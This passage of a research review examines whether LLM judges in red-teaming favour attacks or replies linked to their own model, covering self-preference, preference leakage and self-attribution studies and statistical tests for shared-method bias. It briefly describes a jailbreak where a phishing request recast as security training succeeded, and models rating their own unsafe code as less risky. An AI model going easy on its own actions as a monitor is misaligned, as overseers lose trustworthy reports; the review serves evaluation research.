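Having a judge reason before its verdict does not reliably reduce self-preference. Chen and colleagues reported that it cut the harmful rate of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics from 57% to 19%. With Roytburg and colleagues' control, reasoning raised that model's excess on mathematics from 9.4 to 18.9 percentage points but removed it on multiple-choice questions. Pombal and colleagues found that reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the instructions task from 84% to 92%. However, the ratio of its false positive rate on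 its own answers to its rate on unrelated answers also rose, from about 1 to 1.6.

### Do newer models recognise their own text?

Tests of self-recognition give conflicting results. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written a given text. Most scored below the 90% they would have got by always answering "no". When asked which of the ten had written a text, they did little better than chance. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work with equally mixed results. In one of those studies, by Davidson and colleagues, models asked to identify their own answer picked the one they considered best.

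That finding complicates the evidence linking recognition to preference. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models whether they had written each answer. On the code task, when judges claimed their own failed code as theirs, they were 1.88 times as likely to wrongly pass it as they were to pass unrelated models' failed code, compared with 0.72 times as likely when they didn't claim it. The gap was much smaller on the other two tasks. Recognition could have caused the leniency, but the same pattern would appear without any recognition if models tend to claim whatever looks good to them.

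The same experiment suggests that familiarity doesn't fully explain the bias. Among the quarter of texts with the lowest perplexity, the nine judges were still 1.48 times as likely to wrongly pass their own code. The ratio was close to 1 for medical answers and instructions, so familiarity may explain more of the bias on some tasks than on others.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) separates the effect of style from that of stated authorship. In its first experiment, models made selections instead of writing text, which removed stylistic clues. Judges gave higher scores to their own selections, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for quality and for each judge's strictness. In the second experiment, the researchers labelled each item with a source. Judges gave their own items an average score of 5.16 when the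 label was correct and 4.60 when it named another model. Familiarity can't explain this difference because the items were identical.

A model can also get cues about authorship from where a text appears in a conversation. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) examined 25 open models and found that 13 internally mark messages that appear in their own role. The mark doesn't depend on who wrote the message, so it isn't evidence that a model recognises its own style, but it could contribute to self-attribution bias, in which a judge is more lenient towards text presented as its own earlier work. A judge that reads the attacker's messages in a new session, as part of an unlabelled transcript, doesn't see them in its own role or presented as its own work.

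## Tests with attackers and judges from the same model or family

The studies that come closest to testing shared-model bias differ in which roles share a model and in whose text the judge grades.

### Judges that grade their own model's attacks

*VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models carry out crimes in a text simulation. An attacker model receives a goal, such as a robbery or a kidnapping, and chooses an action each turn. A judge model estimates the probability of each possible outcome, the software picks one at random using those probabilities, and a "world manager" model updates the simulated world. The judge therefore rates the attacker's own actions, as there is no separate target whose replies it could grade.

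Eight models played the attacker, and Doubao-1.6, a ByteDance model, judged most of the runs. To compare judges on the same turns, the team had Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Doubao-1.8 also rate about 400 turns from those runs. All four judges rated 374 of the turns, or about 47 per attacker. Of the 32 attacker-judge pairs, one has the same model in both roles and four have different models from the same company.

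For each combination, the team calculated the average probability that the judge gave to the attacker's actions succeeding at least in part. They then defined

deviation = (judge's average for this attacker − judge's average for all attackers) − (the same difference, averaged over the other three judges)

The first bracket removes the judge's general leniency. Subtracting the second removes the attacker's skill, to the extent that the other judges measure it correctly. Doubao-1.6 rated its own model's actions 3.3 percentage points above its average for all attackers. The other judges rated the same actions 4.9, 3.1 and 4.2 points above their own averages, a mean of 4.1. The deviation is 3.3 − 4.1 = −0.8, so Doubao-1.6 rated its own model slightly lower, relative to its average, than the other judges did.

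| Judge | Attacker | Relationship | Deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.6 | Doubao-1.6 | Same model | −0.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Same company | +4.6 |
| Doubao-1.8 | Doubao-1.6 | Same company | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-4.1 | Same company | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5 | Same company | −2.1 |
| 27 other pairs | | Different companies | −6.5 to +5.1 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that the judges didn't favour their own models, because all five deviations lie within the range for unrelated pairs. The four same-company deviations also average almost exactly zero. But the range is so wide that a deviation caused by bias could easily fall within it too. Both of its extremes come from Doubao-1.8, which gave every attacker similarly high scores, from 0.84 to 0.90. Such a judge looks harsh towards the best attacker and generous towards the worst, because the formula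 adjusts for a judge's average score but not for how widely its scores are spread.

Doubao-1.8 comes from the same company as Doubao-1.6 and could have shared a preference for its text, which would have hidden the preference in the original comparison. Recalculating the deviations from the published averages without Doubao-1.8 leaves the same-model deviation slightly negative. The range for unrelated models narrows to between −5.3 and +3.9, and Gemini-3-Flash's deviation for Gemini-2.5-Pro falls to about +2.8, which is still inside that range.

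The conclusion therefore holds, but the same-model result comes from a single pair and has no confidence interval. It makes a very large effect unlikely for Doubao-1.6 but doesn't rule out a modest one, and another model might behave differently.

The same paper has a more precise test of two models grading their own attacks. Doubao-1.6 and Gemini-2.5-Pro each read the action logs of all 960 main runs and scored them from 1 to 5 for deception, teamwork, hiding evidence and technical skill. The team measured how much higher each model scored its own runs than the other model did, and subtracted the same gap for everyone else's runs. The result was −0.007 levels for Doubao-1.6 and −0.074 for Gemini-2.5-Pro. The 95% confidence intervals reach only +0.084 and +0.014, so any preference for their own runs was probably less than a tenth of a level. (If both models overrated the same runs, this comparison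 would miss it.)

One result in *VirtualCrime* does fit a same-model advantage. As an attacker, Doubao-1.6 won 70.8% of its runs, more than any other model, although it ranked only fifth on the success of individual actions. Doubao-1.6 was also the judge and world manager in those runs, so the simulated guards may have reacted in ways that an attacker built on the same model could predict. However, Qwen3-Max, which had no such overlap, also ranked higher on wins (third) than on individual actions (sixth), so the gap between the two rankings may have nothing to do with shared models. The 374-turn test can't settle this because it keeps the situations fixed and changes only the rater.

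### Judges that grade models trained on their text

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied in *Preference Leakage* judges that grade text their own model influenced but didn't write. This is the nearest equivalent to a red-teaming judge grading a reply to its own model's attack, except that the influence comes through training. A "generator" model writes example answers, a smaller "student" model trains on them, and a judge compares the student's answers with another student's. Preference leakage is the advantage a student gets when the judge is related to its generator.

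GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The team trained copies of two base models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three generators then served as judges and compared the students in pairs on two sets of general questions. For each student, the team calculated

leakage = (win rate from its own generator − average win rate from both judges) ÷ average win rate from both judges

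and averaged the result over the two students in the pair. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student to Gemini's in 60% of comparisons, and Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student in 40%. The average is 50%, and 60% is a fifth higher, so the leakage for GPT-4o's student is 20%. Gemini's student also wins 60% from its own generator and 40% from GPT-4o, so the score for the pair is 20%. When two students are evenly matched like this, the score equals the gap between the judges in percentage points.

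| Generators and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is large in the two pairs that include Gemini and almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o and Llama may give high scores to similar answers. If so, a red team that replaced one with the other as judge would have different models as attacker and judge, but the new judge would still favor much the same answers.

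These scores don't show that the judges were wrong. If GPT-4o favored thorough answers and Gemini favored short ones, each would teach its student to write that way and then prefer that student's answers, even if it applied its own standard consistently. The main experiment has no human ratings to show which judge was more accurate. The equivalent in red teaming would be an attacker and a judge that share a standard of compliance, rather than a judge that favors familiar prose.

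Li and colleagues distinguish three ways a generator and judge can be related. They can be the same model, one can inherit from the other through fine-tuning or training on its output, or they can belong to the same family, such as different versions of GPT. The team compared these relationships using GPT-4o, Gemini and the Mistral students.

| Relationship between generator and judge | Average leakage |
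|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (for example, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (for example, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

Nearly all of the effect remained when one model was derived from the other, so an attacker fine-tuned from the judge's model may be almost equivalent to an exact copy for this purpose. Using a different model from the same family cut the effect by more than half. However, the judges from the older series were also weaker and may have missed differences in style that a better judge would have noticed.

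#### Training a target and prompting it

An attacker normally changes what the target writes through a prompt, without changing the target itself. Li and colleagues have some evidence on how this differs from training. Leakage was 23.6% when they fine-tuned students on the generator's answers, and 5.2% when they trained them on the generator's choices between pairs of answers. When they only put four of the generator's answers in the prompt as examples, leakage was −2.7%, which gives no sign of favouritism.

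The last result suggests that a judge doesn't favor a reply much more just because its own model wrote part of the prompt. This is only one comparison, though, and ordinary examples probably influence a reply less than an attack that dictates its format or puts it inside a story. The result also doesn't cover judges that read the attacker's messages.

Leakage also rose with the share of training data that came from the generator, and there was no clear threshold below which it disappeared. The smallest student models showed the most leakage, perhaps because they learned repeated surface features more readily than content.

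The judges didn't need to recognise their students' answers to favour them. When asked whether a single answer came from their own student, they were right 41% to 53% of the time, about as often as by guessing. But a small classifier trained for the task identified, with 82.4% accuracy, which of three students had written an answer, so the students had clearly picked up distinctive habits. These habits could have influenced the judges even though the judges couldn't tell whose they were, which fits the familiarity explanation of self-preference.

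To find out which features of the answers contributed to the leakage, the team had another model rewrite them while keeping their meaning. For the GPT and Gemini pair, leakage fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewrite removed stylistic features, to 9.8% when it changed the formatting, and to 11.2% when it changed the wording. For the Llama and Gemini pair, leakage fell less, from 18.8% to between 14.5% and 18.2%. Style and format explain part of the effect, but much of it remained after each rewrite.

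Leakage was lowest for questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics problems, and higher for writing and programming. A red-teaming judge with a precise criterion should therefore show less leakage. Style matters little when the judge decides whether the bank's assistant stated another customer's balance, but it could matter more when the judge decides whether the reply was "harmful".

### Why favouritism can lower a success rate

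A judge can favour a text by rating its quality higher or its risk lower. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues measured both effects in models that rated their own actions, in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026). They gave ten models the same action in different formats. In the baseline format, the action appears in a new conversation as something to review. In another, it appears as the model's own previous turn, and the next message asks for a rating. In a third, the model acts and rates its action in one response.

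Models often rated an action as less risky, or more correct, when they had just taken it than when they saw it in a new conversation. In one setting, after hidden instructions had led a model to write unsafe code, it was five times as likely to approve the code in the same conversation as in a new one. Ratings given in the same conversation were also less informative. In one test, ratings were scored on how well they separated working code from failing code, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the code was in the previous turn and 0.89 when the rating came in the same response as the code.

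Telling a model that it had written the code typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. The effect appeared mainly when a model rated an action it had generated itself, and it was often much weaker when the team inserted another model's action into its turn. The measurement therefore covers only the case where a model acts and then rates that action in the same conversation.

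Khullar and colleagues' experiments tested models rating their own actions in the same conversation. A final judge that reads a finished transcript in a new conversation is not in that position. An attacker that scores replies as it goes is closer to it, but it grades the target's reply rather than its own action. The sizes of the effects in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to red teaming. Their direction is more useful, because lower risk ratings would reduce the measured attack success rate, while higher quality ratings would raise it.

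Suppose the bank's assistant confirms that the $2,000 transfer would go through, and an unbiased judge would score the reply 0.5 for both compliance and harm. Another judge shifts its scores by 0.1 in favour of any text linked to its own model. This judge scores the reply 0.6 when prompted to rate how fully it meets the attacker's goal, but 0.4 when prompted to rate how harmful it is. With a cutoff of 0.5, the attack succeeds under the first prompt and fails under the second, although the judge's bias is the same.

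Many grading prompts require the judge to rate both whether a reply is detailed and usable and whether it is dangerous. Favouritism would raise the first rating and lower the second. These effects could cancel, so an unchanged success rate is not enough to show that the judge is impartial. The results from *VirtualCrime* do not settle how judges treat harm, because its four judges rated whether actions would work and the two models that scored the logs rated sophistication.

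### Judges that grade their own model or company as target

In *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), the same three models serve as targets and judges, but the attacker is a separate model. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 each judged every target's replies, so a third of the roughly 336 verdicts were on the judge's own replies. A fine-tuned Llama model wrote the attacks and did not receive the judges' scores.

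The test was far too small to measure favouritism, and Owiredu-Ashley states that the data can't show the direction or size of any bias from self-judging. Only four attacks succeeded in 15 conversations, and most scores were 1 or 2 on a five-point scale. For example, when GPT-5.2 refused to write a phishing email, GPT-5.2 and Claude scored the refusal at 1, while Gemini scored it at 2 because it gave credit for acknowledging the topic. After the attacker recast the request as security training, GPT-5.2 complied and all three judges gave a 4 or a 5.

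The attacker in this test was loosely related to the judges because its training data included attacks written by GPT-4o-mini, an older model from the developer of GPT-5.2. This link isn't apparent from the models' names. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that links of this kind can matter, although this one is weaker than any they tested.

*BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026) has more data on judges and targets from the same company. It tested how well models follow written rules, such as financial regulations and AI developers' own guidelines. Only one of the four test prompts for each rule applied adversarial pressure. Claude Opus 4.5 judged all the replies. Gemini 3.7 Flash then regraded 1,732 of them and GPT-5.4 regraded 940. No judge was also a target, so the study didn't test how a model grades its own replies.

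If Claude Opus 4.5 had favoured Claude models, their scores should have fallen relative to those of the other targets when an outside judge replaced it. The table shows these relative changes. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean better compliance with the rules.

| Target | Change under Gemini 3.7 Flash | Change under GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.008 | +0.008 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.017 | +0.045 |
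| GPT-4o | +0.053 | +0.005 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.013 | +0.014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.124 | −0.056 |
| Gemma 2 9B (also from Google) | +0.072 | −0.009 |

Three of the four changes for Claude models are increases, whereas favouritism by Claude Opus 4.5 would produce decreases. Rhodes and Singer describe Haiku's two increases of 0.008 as the one result that could support favouritism, but those increases are in the wrong direction to support it. Google's judge didn't consistently favour Google's models either. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's relative score more than any other target's and raised Gemma's the most.

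The judges' general strictness affected scores much more than any favouritism towards their own company's models. Compared with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored the targets 0.037 higher on average and GPT-5.4 scored them 0.098 lower. The score of a single target varied by as much as 0.216 between judges, but the ranking of the targets hardly changed. This is decent evidence that judges from these companies don't strongly favour their own company's other models when they grade rule-following. It doesn't show whether a judge would favour replies to attacks that its own model had written.

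*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes another check for favouritism within a family. Three judges vote on whether an AI reviewer has found an error that the researchers planted in a scientific paper. By chance, the judge from the reviewer's own family would be the lone dissenter in a third of split votes. It was the lone dissenter in 25.2% of 107 split votes on astrophysics papers and 23.2% of 108 on machine-learning papers.

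These totals alone can't show whether the judges were biased. A judge that favoured its family's reviewer would seldom dissent when the other two judges said the reviewer had found the error, but would dissent more often than chance when they said the reviewer had missed it. These tendencies could offset each other in the total, so it is more useful to compare the two kinds of split vote.

*Corporate Loyalty* (2026), which examines whether AI systems play down their creators' controversies, also checks whether its judges favour their own companies. The estimates of this bias for seven companies ranged from −0.005 to +0.016, and none was statistically significant. But a judge could treat its company fairly and still favour the writing style of that company's models.

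### Auditing tools that vary the attacker or the judge

Anthropic's tests with Petri 2.0 come close to the comparison that would isolate shared-model bias. For each target, GPT-5.1 judged 181 transcripts from its own audits and 181 from Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Gemini 3 Pro, which is related to neither auditor, judged the same 362 transcripts. If GPT-5.1 scored its own transcripts higher relative to Sonnet's than Gemini did, that would be evidence of bias towards its own audits. However, the averages Anthropic published don't separate the pairs of auditor and judge.

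*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports what happens when the attacker changes and the judge stays the same. Bloom is a tool for measuring how often a model shows a particular behaviour, such as flattery. A model invents test scenarios, then plays the user in each conversation and simulates the results of any software tools. A judge scores each finished conversation from 1 to 10. In the team's published benchmarks of 16 models, Claude Opus 4.1 did all of these jobs.

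In a separate experiment, Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios and judged the results, while four models took turns conducting the conversations. The targets were three models instructed to behave in an unusual way and normal versions of the same models. A good test should give the unusual models much higher scores than the normal ones. The gaps were largest overall when Opus 4.1 also conducted the conversations. For one behaviour, growing more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, the gap was about one point when GPT-5 conducted the conversations and about six with the other models.

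This could mean that Opus 4.1 favoured conversations it had conducted itself, or that it was better at drawing out the behaviour. Skill seems the more likely explanation. If Opus 4.1 had simply added a point to the score of each of its own conversations, the scores for the normal and unusual models would have risen together and the gap between them wouldn't have changed. Bias towards Opus 4.1 also isn't needed to explain GPT-5's poor result, since the other models that conducted conversations did about as well as Opus 4.1 on that behaviour.

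A shared standard could still have widened the gap if Opus 4.1 steered conversations towards the same signs of enthusiasm that it looked for as judge, because the unusual models would then have shown more of those signs than the normal ones. Only Opus 4.1 judged these conversations, so the results can't separate that effect from skill. The AI4I comparison of search scorers had a similar problem, because the target or attack method changed along with the scorer.

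Gupta and colleagues also compared judges' scores with human scores on 40 transcripts from various tests. Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the humans, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The team had refined the judging instructions using those two models' mistakes, which probably improved their agreement. The high correlation makes it unlikely that Opus 4.1's scores were mostly noise, but a judge that added one point to every score would have the same correlation. To detect favouritism, the team would have had to compare Opus 4.1's errors on conversations it had conducted with its errors on other models' conversations.

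Users of Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* and *Petri Bloom* can now choose the auditor (the attacker) and judge separately. However, the example commands in the documentation for both tools use Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and GPT-5 mini as the target. Anyone who copies these commands will therefore use an auditor and judge from the same family.

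## Tests that detect a shared method

Survey researchers have several statistical tests for common method variance. Most look for patterns in the correlations among many ratings. A red team that keeps only one pass-or-fail verdict per reply can't use these tests, because it can calculate a success rate from those verdicts but not correlations.

If the team also keeps the search scorer's verdicts, it has a single correlation, say 0.7, which could come from real differences in compliance, a shared standard, or both. Pass-or-fail verdicts also limit the maximum correlation. If one judge passes 5% of replies and another passes 50%, their verdicts can't correlate above 0.23, even if the two judges would rank the replies identically.

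### Collecting more than one rating

The search scorer and the final judge could each rate every reply from 0 to 10 for specificity, usefulness and refusal. All three ratings reflect compliance, with refusal counting in reverse. The bank assistant's reply about the $2,000 transfer might score 6 for refusal, because it withholds the balance, and 5 for usefulness, because the attacker still learns something. A fourth rating, for formatting, could serve as a marker, which is a measure that should be unrelated to compliance but comes from the same rater on the same scale.

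The team can turn such ratings into verdicts later. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected graded scores from seven judges and applied the cutoffs themselves, so the judges' own cutoffs didn't distort the comparison.

Asking for all the ratings at once risks a halo effect, in which one strong impression influences every rating. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has judges rate one criterion per call for this reason, but the benefit is uncertain. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared 12 judges with human annotators and found that separate calls made little difference on average. When the judges also had to explain their verdicts, separate calls reduced every judge's agreement with the annotators.

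Ratings of different qualities can also correlate because the qualities themselves tend to occur together. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, judges' raw ratings correlated at 0.48 to 0.79 across qualities, mostly because good writers tend to be good at several things. After a statistical adjustment for this, the average correlation was 0.26. A high correlation between specificity and usefulness is therefore weak evidence of a halo effect.

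### Harman's single-factor test

Factor analysis looks for a few unmeasured variables, called factors, that could explain why many ratings rise and fall together. Harman's test puts all the ratings into one analysis and checks how much of their total variance the first factor explains. By convention, more than 50% is a warning of common method bias. In the usual version of the test, if every pair of k ratings has the same positive correlation r, then

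first factor's share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

With three compliance ratings from each of two raters, k is 6 and the share exceeds 50% when r exceeds 0.40. With only two ratings, any positive correlation pushes the share above 50% and triggers the test's warning.

A large first factor can result from accurate ratings rather than a method shared by the search scorer and final judge. If two unrelated judges are very accurate, and compliance explains 81% of the variance in each rating, every correlation is 0.81, the first factor's share is 84%, and the test falsely indicates bias. The test can also miss a shared method. If compliance explains only 9% of the variance in each rating and a shared method explains 25%, the correlations are 0.34 and the first factor's share is 45%, so the data pass even though most of what the ratings have in common is method.

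Real results are just as ambiguous. In *AI-Automation Tooling in Computer Engineering Education* (2026), one factor explained 73.1% of the variance in students' answers to 12 questions. The paper suggests that the students may have had one general attitude to the tools, or that answering everything in one sitting may have biased their answers. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave language models 45 questionnaires and found that the first component explained 47.1% of the variance. This is under the conventional limit, but the paper treats it as a substantial shared tendency in how models respond.

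Podsakoff and colleagues (2024) advise against using Harman's test in any situation. The 50% limit is arbitrary, the test doesn't correct anything, and data can pass it and still contain a good deal of bias. A newer version checks whether a one-factor model fits the data worse than the researcher's own model. It usually does, but that doesn't rule out bias.

Tests based on correlations cannot detect a judge that is equally lenient towards every reply, because equal leniency leaves the correlations unchanged.

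### Correcting with a marker

The marker correction starts from the idea that a rating of formatting should be unrelated to compliance. If the two correlate anyway, the correlation, m, is an estimate of what the shared method contributes. For an observed correlation r between two compliance ratings,

corrected correlation = (r − m) ÷ (1 − m)

Suppose the search scorer's usefulness ratings correlate at 0.60 with the final judge's specificity ratings, and formatting correlates with each at 0.15. The corrected value is (0.60 − 0.15) ÷ (1 − 0.15) = 0.53. The formula assumes that the method explains the same share, m, of the variance in every rating, and that a shared method can only raise correlations.

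Formatting is a doubtful marker for red teaming because refusals are often a short paragraph, whereas full answers tend to be numbered steps. This difference alone could produce an m of 0.40 without any bias, and the correction would then reduce a real correlation of 0.60 to 0.33. But a marker unrelated to compliance can miss shared bias. If attacker and judge both treat fictional framing as harmless, that belief affects ratings of harm and usefulness but not necessarily ratings of layout. Podsakoff and colleagues similarly note that a marker in a survey is unlikely to detect people's implicit theories or their wish to be consistent.

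Researchers should choose a suitable marker in advance, but many don't do this well. *Marker Variable Choice, Reporting, and Interpretation* reviewed 398 articles and 41 dissertations that used markers, and found inappropriate choices and too little explanation of how researchers made them.

### A latent method factor

A more elaborate approach adds an unmeasured method factor to a statistical model and gives each rating its own loadings on compliance and on the method. The researcher fits the model with and without the method factor. If the factor clearly improves the fit, the researcher keeps it and checks whether the relationships of interest still hold. Because each rating has its own loadings, the method can affect usefulness ratings more than refusal ratings, which the simple marker correction doesn't allow.

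This technique works badly without a marker. Podsakoff and colleagues cite a simulation by Richardson and colleagues in which it was right about the presence or absence of method variance only about 41% of the time. In red teaming, the difficulty is that if one model supplies all six compliance ratings, its habits and the replies' real compliance can both affect every rating, and the analysis cannot separate the two effects. Even when the analysis finds a shared factor, that factor could represent a halo, a shared prompt or a real quality that the researcher forgot to measure.

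Adding the formatting ratings gives the method factor some independent content. The factor is then only as good as those ratings are as a marker, so a real link between numbered steps and compliance would again look like method variance.

Podsakoff and colleagues do support a version that replaces the marker with a direct measure of a suspected cause, such as a survey respondent's tendency to give socially acceptable answers. If the judge is an open model, a red team could measure familiarity by perplexity, as Wataoka and colleagues did, and check whether the judge rates familiar replies higher than unfamiliar ones that comply equally well. This would test only the familiarity explanation. The attacker and judge could still share a misconception about what counts as harm.

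### The collinearity test

Kock (2015), in *Common method bias in PLS-SEM*, recommends a test based on how well each variable can be predicted from all the others. R² is the share of its variance that they predict, and the variance inflation factor is

VIF = 1 ÷ (1 − R²)

A VIF above 3.3, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.70, is a warning sign of common method bias. Kock proposes treating a model as free of this bias if no variable exceeds that value.

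One simulation generated 300 responses to a questionnaire with three constructs and six questions on each. In the contaminated version, the method explained 36% of the variance in every answer. This raised the estimated relationships between the constructs by 22% to 40%, yet the data passed the usual validity checks. The VIFs were 2.62, 2.35 and 3.72, and only the last was high enough to trigger a warning. Published surveys average only about 24% method variance, so they might well pass the test despite being biased.

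The developers of SmartPLS, a program for the same kind of analysis, left the test out because they saw too little evidence that it was useful, as one of them, Jan-Michael Becker, explained in the forum thread *Full Collinearity VIF*. Researchers still rely on it. For example, *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), which compares how people view two chatbots, reports values of up to 2.67 as showing no sign of a dominant method factor.

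For attackers and judges, this test can't distinguish shared bias from accurate agreement. If the only variables are the search score and the final score, the VIF exceeds 3.3 when they correlate above about 0.83. Both scores are supposed to measure compliance, so the test would flag two accurate judges from different developers. It might also miss a bias shared by two careless judges.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

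Campbell and Fiske's matrix makes better use of the extra ratings because it requires more than one method. Here the traits could be specificity and usefulness, and the methods could be judge A, judge B and a human grader. Different judges' ratings of the same trait should correlate more strongly than one judge's ratings of different traits.

Suppose judge A's ratings of specificity and usefulness correlate at 0.75, while the two judges' ratings of usefulness correlate at 0.50. Judge A's rating habits probably account for some of the 0.75. To test whether the attacker matters, the team needs one correlation matrix for attacker A's replies and another for attacker B's. A similar gap in both would suggest that judge A has the same habits whichever model wrote the attack. A gap only for attacker A would fit shared-model bias, though attacker A's replies might also be harder to rate.

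*EviDial* (2026), a study of automated depression assessment, shows how sensitive the matrix is to choices in the analysis. The study treats nine symptoms as traits and five assessment protocols as methods. Correlations averaged 0.738 for the same symptom under different protocols and 0.309 for different symptoms under the same protocol. When the team subtracted each participant's average, these fell to 0.620 and −0.069. Before this subtraction, the figures were 0.84 and 0.51 in the Chinese data, and 0.55 and 0.05 in the English data. *EviDial* cautions that these correlations don't confirm that the measures are valid.

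The choice of methods matters most. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes a matrix for evaluating language models in which the methods are a direct question, a paraphrase, another language and a persona. Comparing results across these methods could expose a judge's sensitivity to wording. But if the same model is used throughout, its tendencies affect every column, and the matrix can't reveal them.

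### Reliability that belongs to the replies

Teams also borrow reliability statistics from classical test theory, the older branch of psychometrics that splits a score into a true part and error. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) shows that these statistics can describe the material being graded instead of the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had built the answers from known parts, so the correct verdicts were certain.

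On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, Haiku got 4.72% of the items wrong. KR-20, a measure of how consistently yes-or-no items rank the answers, was 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have looked no more reliable. In simulations with Haiku's error rate, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. Two other statistics that teams might mistake for accuracy were also mediocre for a perfect judge.

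Comparing a judge's reliability on its own model's attacks with its reliability on other models' attacks can mislead, because the reliability coefficient depends on how varied the replies are. It rises when an attacker draws out both flat refusals and full help, and falls when an attacker gets mostly partial help. Zhu recommends computing any such coefficient on correct labels too, and concludes that a claim about the judge needs either correct labels or more than one way of scoring, such as several judges or differently worded prompts. The study has only one judge and a small set of questions, but the argument follows from the design and would hold for any judge.

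A judge's verdicts can also be stable because it misses changes that matter. The seven judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. At matched settings, they kept the same verdict after 94.5% of edits that preserved the meaning, but changed it after only 31.9% of edits that should have changed the verdict.

### Crossing attackers and judges

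In a crossed design, every judge grades the replies obtained by every attacker. This tests for shared-model bias much more directly than the correlations do, and it needs only pass-or-fail verdicts. Suppose the results are as follows.

| | Attacker A's attempts | Attacker B's attempts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A passes | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Judge B passes | 22% | 18% | 4 points |

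Looking only at judge A, attacker A seems ten points better than attacker B. Looking only at attacker A's attempts, judge A seems eight points too generous. Neither figure measures shared-model bias, because the first includes attacker A's real strength and the second includes judge A's general leniency. To remove both, write each cell as

pass rate = baseline + attacker's strength + judge's leniency + own-pair effect

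where the own-pair effect applies only when attacker and judge are the same model. The attackers' strengths and the judges' leniency cancel in the difference between the differences, called the interaction:

30 − 20 − 22 + 18 = 6 points

The six points are the sum of both models' own-pair effects. Each effect could be 3 points, or A's could be 8 and B's −2. If A favoured itself by 5 points and B penalised itself by 5, the interaction would be zero.

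Adding a judge C that is unrelated to either model would split the total own-pair effect between judges A and B. If C passes five points more of A's attempts than of B's, the best estimate of the real difference in strength is five points. Judge A's gap of ten points then implies an own-pair effect of five points, and judge B's gap of four points implies an effect of one point.

#### How many replies it takes

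If each cell has its own 500 replies, the standard error of the interaction is about 3.7 points. This is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p) ÷ 500 across the cells, where p is each cell's pass rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −1 to 13 points, so a difference that looks substantial in the table could be due to chance. Detecting a true interaction of six points with 80% probability would take about 1,500 replies per cell.

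Having both judges grade the same replies gives a more precise estimate from fewer replies. Suppose that among attacker A's 500 replies, judge A passes 10% that judge B fails, and judge B passes 2% that judge A fails. For attacker B's 500 replies, the figures are 5% and 3%. The pass rates are the same as before, but the standard error falls to 2.0 points, the interval narrows to about 2 to 10, and the team needs 1,000 replies instead of 2,000. The precision improves because whatever makes a reply hard or easy affects both judges and mostly cancels when they are compared, as *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* notes about comparisons within one respondent. The gain is smaller if the judges seldom agree.

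These calculations treat replies as independent, but five attempts at one goal tend to succeed or fail together, so the team should calculate the uncertainty across goals. It should also look for effects in both directions, because in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026), a model that rated its own survey answers scored them 0.23 points too low on average.

If judge A also scored replies during attacker A's search, it has already selected the remaining replies by its own standard. The interaction between attacker and judge then reflects both that selection and any favouritism in the final verdict. To separate the two, both judges would also have to grade the discarded replies.

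#### Crossed designs in practice

In the selection experiment in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models each made 30 selections of story elements. The same ten models then each scored all 300 selections three times, for 9,000 scores in total. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap in favour of its own selections, at 1.09 points on a seven-point scale, but almost every other judge rated Kimi's selections highly too.

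The team then fitted a model much like the equation above, with one own-pair effect for all ten judges, and estimated that effect at 0.18 points. The estimate fell to 0.003 (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06) after they removed two judges whose ratings were nearly all one of two adjacent scores. When they kept all ten and let the effect differ by judge, the average effect wasn't significant, but the individual effects had a standard deviation of around half a point. The average can therefore be near zero even when some judges favour themselves and others do the reverse.

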